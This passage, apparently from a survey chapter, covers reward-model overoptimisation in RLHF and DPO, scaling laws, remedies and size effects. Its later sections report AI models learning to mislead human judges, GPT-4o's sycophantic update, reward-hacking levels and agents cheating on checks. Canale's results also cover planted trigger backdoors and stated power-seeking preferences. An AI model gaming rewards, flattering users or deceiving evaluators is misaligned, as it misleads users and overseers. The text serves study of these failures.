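Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model, so it has no proxy to query on unfamiliar answers, but overoptimisation still occurs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty coefficients, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

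As the divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO overoptimised less than the other two methods.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But their formula for best-of-n, a quadratic curve in d, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore confirms that the win rate rises and then falls, but it doesn't confirm the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula.

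Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons, which are too few to determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons of the first and second that gave opposite results. DPO's loss is lowest whenever training has left the ratio between those two answers' probabilities unchanged. A policy that splits its probability equally between them meets this condition, but so does one that almost always writes the third answer, which was never compared. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so they allow many more such solutions. In a small simulated task with one comparison, all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data.

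### What a given number of comparisons can achieve

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no simple law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the gold reward of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain over the starting policy is at most

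$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The two terms in the minimum are separate limits. Raising the average of a normal distribution by δ requires at least δ²/(2σ²) nats, so K nats can raise it by at most σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the M comparisons, which involve at most 2M answers and give the policy no information about any others. At best, the policy can pick the best relevant answer among those, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln N) above the average.

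Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers gives their full ranking, and choosing by that ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large.

If σ and p are both 1, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.9, and a million allow 5.4, so ten times as much data raises the ceiling by 9%. The formula also suggests a KL budget of ln(1 + 2pM), about 12 nats for 100,000 comparisons, because going beyond that can't raise the ceiling. But someone training a real model doesn't know p, so the formula shows how the budget should grow with the data but not where to set it.

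The formula doesn't predict that quality falls past that budget. The ideal reward model in the proof scores each answer at its expected quality given the data. With such a model, the average gold reward equals the average proxy reward, and quality levels off with extra optimisation. The fall in real experiments comes from reward models that are worse than their data allow.

#### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers, then either picked the best of n or reweighted the answers with the formula for the optimal policy. They recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

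For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels and best-of-n, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, one in √M 80% and a straight line in M 57%. Gains clearly slow as data accumulate. The evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is weaker. Statistical tests favoured √(ln M) for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, but ln M fitted slightly better when the smallest proxy was trained on noisy labels.

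Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve therefore mixes the effect of more comparisons with that of more varied prompts. The fit is smooth from 600 comparisons up, with no sign of the threshold at 2,000. That threshold may depend on the pretrained models that the proxies start from. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies or use human labels.

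### Remedies

If the problem is that the policy's answers are unlike the reward model's training data, one remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of repeating this. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score would be higher by βd ln k than after a single round covering d. This is equivalent to replacing α with α + β ln k, which multiplies both the distance at which the gold score peaks and the gain at that peak by k.

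Experiments show a smaller benefit. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, but most of the improvement had come by the third. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best.

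These runs don't test the prediction exactly, because the most successful version restarted from the fine-tuned model in every round instead of accumulating distance from round to round. When training continued from the previous policy and that policy had already overoptimised, the average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even with a retrained reward model.

**Ensembles.** Another remedy is to train several reward models and score answers lower when the models disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies with different seeds and used either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter proxies, this improved the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30%, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were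 wrong. Neither rule led to overoptimisation in these tests, but a plain average did when the labels were noisy.

PPO still overoptimised against the ensembles, though less than against a single proxy. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped the overoptimisation without noticeably lowering the final gold score. With a single proxy, stopping it required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the score significantly.

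An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models on three tasks, two of which used human preference data. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members shared one. But policies trained against the more diverse ensembles still learned to write summaries that were too long when the reward was for quality and too short when it was for factual accuracy, and assistants still gave formulaic answers.

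**Early stopping.** Stopping when quality peaks keeps all of the gain so far and needs no new reward model. In Wolf and colleagues' first round, it would have meant ending the run well before 200 nats. In Rafailov and colleagues' weakly penalised runs, it would often have saved three quarters of the training. But the experimenters could see the peak only because they had a gold score or an outside judge. The proxy score doesn't show where the peak is, and copying a stopping point from another run is risky because the peak is sensitive to α/β. Without a gold model, an experimenter has to pay for new judgements of several checkpoints and can then keep the one the judges prefer.

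## Which results change with model size

Large developers have changed much of the procedure that small runs follow, and several trends bend or reverse as models grow.

### A small run beside a large one

Rane and colleagues show what fits on one consumer graphics card. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), by contrast, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study of how reinforcement learning improves with more computing power.

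| | Rane and colleagues | Khatri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1.2 billion parameters, of which about 4 million change | 8 billion parameters, or a larger mixture-of-experts model |
| Hardware | One card with 16 GB of memory | Data-centre GPUs, some generating answers and others training |
| Length of a run | 22 to 77 minutes | Up to 100,000 GPU-hours |
| Usual batch | 4 prompts with 1 or 2 answers each | 48 prompts with 16 answers each |
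| Longest answer | 64 or 128 tokens | About 14,000 tokens, in some runs 32,000 |
| Reward | A reward model trained on 8,000 comparisons | A check of the final result of a maths problem |
| KL penalty | β = 0.05 | None |
| Evaluation | Reward model scores during training | Share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out problems |

The small PPO run took 42 minutes, so the longest large run used about 140,000 times as much GPU time, on faster GPUs. But the differences in procedure matter more than this ratio. A finding about β doesn't apply to a run without a KL penalty. The large runs also can't be used to test how well a policy resists a faulty reward model, because they have no reward model.

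The number of answers per prompt can also change a conclusion. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers per prompt, and most of the improvement came from increasing the number from 1 to 4. With four answers and a 32-billion-parameter reward model, PPO averaged 53.5 on five benchmarks and GRPO averaged 53.6. Rane and colleagues' limit of two answers per prompt may explain the large gap they found between the two algorithms, though the studies measure success differently.

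The use of data differs too. Rane and colleagues took their comparisons and the prompts for training the policy from the same dataset, so the reward model may have been trained on some of those prompts. That could make its scores more reliable during the run than on new requests.

Neither study covers agent tasks, in which a model calls tools over many turns. The code released with *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* includes a version of PPO for such tasks, but the paper reports no experiments with it. Single-turn training doesn't require working out which of many tool calls led to success.

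### Failures below 500 million parameters

The experiments in that paper are fifteen PPO runs on five models of 70 to 410 million parameters, three from the Pythia family and two from another open family, SmolLM2. Each model learned to continue simple stories, news articles and Wikipedia articles, with a separate run for each kind of text. To get comparisons without human labellers, the researchers damaged reference texts by cutting them off mid-sentence, shuffling their sentences or swapping in text from another example. The reward model learned to prefer the undamaged version.

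One of the two technical faults that stopped runs from working involved the policy's LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that are trained while the original network stays fixed. Some versions of a common software library marked the adapter from fine-tuning as untrainable when PPO loaded it. The program still generated answers and computed losses, but the policy never changed. Merging the adapter into the network and attaching a new one fixed this.

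The other fault was numerical overflow. The 16-bit number format bfloat16 is so coarse that the closest values it can represent on either side of a log-probability of −10 are −9.94 and −10.06. In models below 200 million parameters, PPO's probability ratios could exceed one million within the first few updates, so the researchers switched to 32-bit numbers.

Rounding the log-probabilities can't be the whole explanation. An error of 0.06 in a log-probability changes the ratio by about 6%, but a ratio of one million corresponds to a log-ratio of 13.8. Larger errors must have arisen inside the network or from faulty updates. The paper's comparison of fixes doesn't identify the cause, because the run that crashed also lacked a reference policy.

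Neither fault is limited to small models. The adapter problem comes from the software, and Khatri and colleagues found that precision also matters at 8 billion parameters. Computing the last layer with 32-bit numbers reduced the mismatch between the generation and training programs, and raised the estimated ceiling on correct answers from 52% to 61%. With all their other improvements in place, the 32-bit layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped the larger mixture-of-experts model.

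#### Does PPO need a fluent starting model?

The paper's main claim about size is that PPO's success depends on a fluent starting model and an informative reward, not on the number of parameters. It measures fluency by perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The paper proposes using PPO only when perplexity after supervised fine-tuning is below 20.

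Each cell in this table gives the perplexity after fine-tuning, followed by the change in average reward from PPO:

| Model | Stories | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M | 51.4; −0.08 | 70.3; −0.19 | 115.1; −0.06 |
| SmolLM2, 135M | 7.0; +0.23 | 18.8; −0.19 | 24.4; +0.02 |
| Pythia, 160M | 13.5; +0.24 | 29.4; −0.20 | 53.5; +0.04 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 5.3; +0.72 | 12.7; 0.00 | 16.7; +0.27 |
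| Pythia, 410M | 6.5; +1.36 | 16.2; −0.26 | 25.4; −1.04 |

None of the seven runs above the threshold gained more than 0.05. Of the eight below it, five gained more than 0.2 and three gained nothing. All three used news articles, and no model of any size improved on news.

The rule therefore sorts 12 of the 15 runs correctly. Predicting a gain for all the story runs and no others gets 13 right, so the kind of text, or the reward model that goes with it, predicts the outcome about as well as fluency does. The two model families also split text into tokens differently, so a perplexity of 20 doesn't mean quite the same thing in each.

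The claim's second condition could explain the failures on news if the reward there was uninformative. But without an independent measure of how informative a reward is, the same explanation can fit any failed run.

The reported win rates add no evidence beyond the reward model's scores, because the researchers calculated them from the average and spread of those scores instead of having a judge compare the answers. PPO was raising the same scores. For the 410-million-parameter model on stories, a gain of 1.36 against a combined spread of 5.41 gives a win rate of 59.9%. The win rates measure how well a model avoids text that looks cut off, shuffled or out of place to the reward model. Only three of the gains were statistically significant.

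The runs were also short, at 250 steps, and the KL penalty may have barely restrained the policy. The paper gives the KL controller's target as 6 nats per token, while OpenAI's 2019 code used 6 nats for a whole 24-token continuation. If the per-token figure is meant literally, a typical token could become about 400 times as likely as under the reference policy.

### Effects that reverse

RLHF can lower a model's scores on tests of general ability, an effect known as the alignment tax. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic measured it across model sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). According to the literature review in Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), on tests that gave no worked examples, RLHF lowered the scores of models below about 10 billion parameters but raised those of the 13-billion and 52-billion models.

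The crossover at 10 billion parameters isn't a general threshold. Ouyang and colleagues found that scores on some public tests fell with InstructGPT, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters, and they greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates. The effect of RLHF also varies between tests of the same model. In one of Hou and colleagues' PPO runs, a 9-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 48.2 to 53.3 in mathematics but fell from 71.4 to 69.4 on a broad test of knowledge.

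Policy size can also reverse the ranking of two reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, a judge model picked one, and the policy was trained on that choice with DPO. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on fixed pairs of human-written stories.

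A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold judge. It compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter judge and policies of four sizes, in runs of about 460 steps:

| Policy | Peak rating with answer-only judge minus peak with reasoning judge | 95% interval | Peak with reasoning judge |
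|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 | −134 to 49 | Near the end |
| 1.7B | +113 | 43 to 176 | Near the end |
| 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | About step 320 |
| 8B | +302 | 158 to 573 | About step 130 |

The reasoning judge did only slightly better than the answer-only judge with the smallest policy, but the answer-only judge did far better with the largest. An experimenter who chose a judge using a 0.6-billion-parameter policy might well have chosen the wrong one for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

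It is uncertain how much of this reflects the quality of the stories. The gold judge was an answer-only model and, like the other models, came from the Qwen3 family. A larger judge preferred the stories from the answer-only runs in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories at the answer-only policy's peak began with the same line. The intervals also do not account for variation between repeated training runs.

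### Do larger policies overoptimise sooner?

A more capable policy could exploit a reward model's errors more. Gao and colleagues tested this in their gold-score experiment by optimising policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was similar for both policies, and the gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence. The larger policy therefore does not seem to have exploited the proxy more, but the two sizes differ only by a factor of five.

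Hou and colleagues tested larger policies, with 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 percentage points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. Gains also shrank as policy size increased when the reward model had 200 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also found that larger policies gain less.

A better policy has fewer mistakes left to correct, so a smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that it exploited the reward model more. The 9-billion-parameter model started at an average of about 32%, so its gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. The 200-billion-parameter model would have had to start at about 71% for its gain of 1.9 points to remove the same share. That would have been very high on these tests for a 2024 model, so the higher starting point probably explains only part of the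 decline in gains.

Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate rewards limit the gains. As training went on, the reward kept rising while most reasoning scores levelled off early, even with more than 200,000 prompts. Replacing a 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the policy's reasoning scores but lowered its score on a test of open-ended conversation. Hou and colleagues did not measure how a gold score changed with KL divergence, so their results can't show whether that score peaks sooner for large policies.

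The story-writing experiment of Raychev and colleagues comes closest to showing that. With the reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 steps and the 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320. With the answer-only judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450, almost at the end of the run, and larger policies did better throughout. The early peak therefore depends on the kind of judge as well as the size of the policy. The reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the others on labelled examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training method.

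Gao and colleagues compare policies at equal KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues compare them at equal numbers of steps, so their results may be compatible. A larger policy that moves further with each step would reach the same peak divergence in fewer steps. Raychev and colleagues can't test this because their records of the divergence are smoothed and incomplete. In practice, the step count from a small policy is a poor guide to when to stop training a larger one. The divergence at which to stop might transfer better, though only the comparison by Gao and colleagues supports that.

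### Predicting the end of a run from its start

Instead of extrapolating from small models to large ones, an experimenter can start the large run and predict how it will continue. Khatri and colleagues do this with a curve that levels off. With C for the computing power used so far, $R_C$ for the share of correct answers at that point and $R_0$ for the share at the start, the curve is

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\, \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

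A is the ceiling that the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Fitting the curve means finding the values of A, B and $C_{\text{mid}}$ that best match the results so far.

Suppose two training recipes start at 20% correct, both with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and makes half its gain in 2,000 GPU-hours. The other has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain in 1,000.

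| GPU-hours | High ceiling | Fast start |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 35% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 8,000 | 52% | 47% |
| 32,000 | 58% | 49% |

A short run can mislead even when the model is the right size. The recipe with the lower ceiling leads until 2,000 GPU-hours, so an experiment that stopped before then would favour it. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, smaller batches and a shorter limit on answer length did better at first, but larger batches and longer answers overtook them.

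For the 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and accurately predicted the results up to 100,000. For the mixture-of-experts model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and accurately predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeated runs of one recipe gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of one another, so smaller differences between recipes mean little.

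The method also separates settings that raise the ceiling from those that mostly change the speed. When Khatri and colleagues changed one setting at a time in a basic recipe, the choice of policy loss and the precision of the last layer affected the ceiling most. Whether they normalised the advantages by prompt, by batch or not at all made almost no difference to it. But when they started from the finished recipe and undid one improvement at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling. Testing a setting in a basic recipe can therefore exaggerate how much it matters in a good one.

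Most small runs are too short for this kind of forecast. Khatri and colleagues discard roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them makes the fit unstable. The fifteen small PPO runs described above took about 16 GPU-hours in total. The comparison is rough, since smaller models and shorter answers need far less compute, but nobody has shown where the predictable part of a small run begins.

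The formula also holds only for a fixed model and dataset. It predicts how a longer run of the same model will perform, and Khatri and colleagues leave laws that span model sizes to future work. The 8-billion-parameter model's curve could not have predicted that the mixture-of-experts model would have a much higher ceiling, or that it would pass the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the compute.

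The method has a further problem when applied to RLHF with a reward model. Khatri and colleagues rewarded answers that matched known solutions, so a rising reward meant more correct answers. Their curve can rise and level off but can't turn down, so if it were fitted to the early part of a gold score that later falls, it would predict a plateau. A curve fitted to the proxy score might predict that score well without showing whether the answers were getting better.

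A mild version of this gap appeared even with checked answers. In runs with small batches, accuracy on held-out problems from the training dataset kept rising after performance on separate tests had stalled.

### Fitting a trend across sizes

Canale measured how the amount of training needed to correct a fault changes with model size. If the computing required is proportional to $N^\alpha$, where N is the number of parameters, an exponent of 0.60 means a model ten times as large needs about four times as much computing. With any exponent below 1, the computing required grows more slowly than the model. Canale published the methods and decision rules before looking at the results, which prevents a researcher from choosing the analysis that gives the neatest trend.

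One analysis used existing data on spam classifiers trained to resist adversarial text. For the other analyses, Canale fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on examples of the desired behaviour. The intervals are wider than usual to allow for several tests at once.

| Fault to correct | Model sizes | Exponent | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier fooled by adversarial text | 8M to 2.6B | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
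| False answers | 0.5B to 72B | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Stated preference for power, survival or wealth | 0.5B to 72B | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreement with the user's stated view | 0.5B to 72B | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

Under the published rule, correcting the first three faults becomes relatively easier as model size increases, and the result for the fourth is undetermined. Canale also planted a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase activates. When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour at every size. When the examples left out the trigger, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of five sizes.

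None of these experiments used RLHF, so the exponents don't transfer to it. They do show how a fitted trend can mislead, because much of the advantage of size came from the small end of the range. The exponent for stated preferences is 0.48 over all sizes, but 0.71 when the fit starts at 3 billion parameters. The exponent for false answers rises from −0.05 to 0.63 when the fit starts at 7 billion.

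This pattern can arise when a total cost combines parts that grow at different rates. Suppose the parts are $9n^{0.3}$ and $n^{1.2}$, where n is the size relative to the smallest model. The total is 10 at n = 1 and 33.8 at n = 10. A power law through those points has an exponent of 0.53 and predicts a cost of 386 at n = 1,000. The true cost is 4,053, because the faster-growing part dominates at that size but not at the two fitted points. Canale proves that when the total is a sum of this kind, a power law fitted to small models always underestimates the cost for larger ones. If one part levels off or disappears with size, the fit can overestimate the cost instead.

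The result at a single model size can also distort the trend. When Canale repeated the measurement of stated preferences on Qwen3 models, the exponent was 0.30 with the smallest model included and 0.85 without it. That model lost general ability during the correction and never met the target. The only planned run of the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, needed far more examples than expected to stop agreeing with users, which suggested a sharp bend in the trend. Two more runs with different random seeds showed no such rise. Large models are expensive to train, so the largest size, which matters most for extrapolation, often has the fewest runs.

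The definition of success matters as well. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, and the target was 10% for all of them. The largest model had very little left to correct. When Canale asked instead how much training it took to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57. (The first figure differs from the −0.05 above because this comparison counts the first time a run met its target.)

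Some trends may also hold for only one family of models. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards. The story-writing experiment and Canale's fine-tuning experiments used only Qwen models, so their trends with size still need testing in other families.

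## What simulated judges and weak policies leave out

A small run can give misleading results even if its settings exactly match those of a large one. Its simulated judge is right by definition, so it never rates a bad answer as good, and its policy may be too weak to do things that a larger one would do.

### Judges who can be wrong

When a gold reward model is the judge, measured quality can fall only because the proxy reward departs from the gold score. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their setup is that it leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want. They cite a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. They also warn that reward models resemble one another. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident answers, growing confidence counts as an improvement in the experiment.

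Simulations can include random mistakes, as when Coste and colleagues made a quarter of the labels wrong. The better of two answers then still wins three comparisons in four, and more data makes the ranking more reliable, but it doesn't correct a bias that judges share. If 60% of people prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one, the reward model's loss is lowest when the wrong answer scores ln 1.5, or 0.41, higher, and extra comparisons only make that estimate more precise.

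The same bias makes approval hard to interpret. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that judges approve and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they approve. The approval rate is then

$$a = c\,t + (1 - c)\,f$$

Suppose half the answers are correct (c = 0.5), and judges approve 90% of correct answers (t = 0.9) and 40% of wrong ones (f = 0.4). They then approve 65% of all answers. Approval rises to 77.5% if training raises the share of correct answers to 75%, or if that share stays the same but judges now approve 65% of wrong answers. An experimenter who sees only the approval rate can't tell which happened.

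### An experiment with 45 human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured correctness and approval separately. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. One reward model for this task was trained on human verdicts on such arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models.

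In the programming task, the policy wrote Python programs and earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This reward simulated the judges, who in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

Thirty-five people then judged the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. They saw answers from before and after PPO without knowing which was which. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that judges approved, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

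| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more often than chance. They spent slightly longer on programs written after PPO (558 seconds instead of 540), so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less, so the problem was the reward, not PPO.

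#### What the models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment, which they had taken for a clear demonstration that models have an incentive to trick people. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code cut the reading passages to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage.

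Under these conditions, a policy can't learn to be right more often. In the formula for approval, $c$ stays near 0.5, so the policy can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The fine-tuned model had already chosen B 88.5% of the time.

They then repeated the general-reward run, this time with the full passages, a newer Llama model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. To separate the causes, they kept the new model and cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The policy therefore failed to learn the task because of the missing text, while the fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or the way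 it answered.

This correction removes most of the support for a general claim about RLHF, but it doesn't establish the opposite. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. If judges approved 70% of them, as in the original study, approved wrong answers would make up 20% of all answers. Before training, 51% of answers were wrong and judges approved 47% of those, which comes to 24% of all answers. A policy can therefore become more persuasive when wrong and still mislead people less often overall.

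The programming result has had less scrutiny. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model.

The original experiment is still informative about tasks where neither the policy nor the judge can determine the truth. Its first author says the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in earlier work had not seen all of it either, although Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other aids. The episode also shows how a limit typical of small experiments can produce a striking result. The older Llama model could process only 4,096 tokens, so some of the input had to be cut, and each corrected run took eight A100 GPUs about three days.

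### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to feedback from users. Unlike paid labellers, who follow instructions about what makes an answer good, users may click thumbs-up just because an answer pleased them.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed its system prompt on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

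According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A weighted sum can behave like this. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0 on signals that favour agreeable answers, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 1. OpenAI has not published its weights, so these are invented:

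| Weight on signals that favour agreement | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

A single change that shifts 0.15 of the weight leaves the candid answer well ahead, but three such changes together put the flattering answer ahead. At the KL-penalised optimum, this becomes a large change in behaviour. With β at 0.1, a weight of 0.15 divides the flattering answer's odds against the candid one under the reference policy by about 37, while a weight of 0.45 multiplies them by 3.3.

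OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small number of people. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions and later called that decision wrong.

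The A/B tests were a weak check because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which training had just begun to use as a reward signal. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the answers were good for them. In a small experiment, grading the policy with the same judge that labelled the comparisons avoids mixing two standards, but it also hides any fault in the judge.

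OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. The episode is good evidence that user approval can diverge from quality in a deployed model, but weaker evidence about how much the new reward contributed.

### Behaviour that a weak policy never finds

Gao and colleagues distinguish ordinary overoptimisation from cases in which a policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models, which had up to 6 billion parameters, were too weak to do this. They warned that stronger models might one day be able to do so, that the fitted curves might then fail, and that the change could be abrupt.

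Even a gradual increase in ability can cause an abrupt change, because PPO can reinforce only what the policy happens to write. If an answer exploits a flaw with probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once among $N$ independent answers is $1 - (1 - p)^N$. The Reddit summarisation runs sampled a million answers each:

| Chance per answer | Chance of appearing in a million answers |
|---|---|
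| 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Over 99.99% |

If a policy becomes a thousand times more likely to write the exploit, it goes from almost never finding it to almost always finding it. A single occurrence changes the policy only slightly, so learning the exploit requires a higher probability than the table suggests, but the transition is just as steep. An exploit's absence from a small run is therefore little evidence that it would be absent with a model much more likely to write it.

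The kinds of reward hacking open to a policy depend on its task as well as its ability. Wang and colleagues' survey divides reward hacking into four levels. Policies may exaggerate surface features such as length, invent reasoning to support an answer, exploit a judge's known biases, or interfere with the tests and tools that produce the reward. The survey's view that policies move up these levels as they become more capable is a hypothesis, and the levels also require different environments. A policy that summarises Reddit posts has no tests or tools to interfere with, so it could not reach the last level even if it were very capable.

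#### How often current models cheat

Models that work as agents have opportunities to cheat, meaning that they can satisfy a check without doing the task. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often they do this. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

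All of these models are strong, so capability alone can't explain differences this large. Training evidently matters a lot, and a curve fitted to small models trained with one procedure would not predict the rate for models trained with another.

An agent that cheats at a low rate can still cheat often. Gray Swan argues in the report quoted by TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If the opportunities were independent, an agent that cheats at a rate of 0.8% per opportunity would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance would be 98%.

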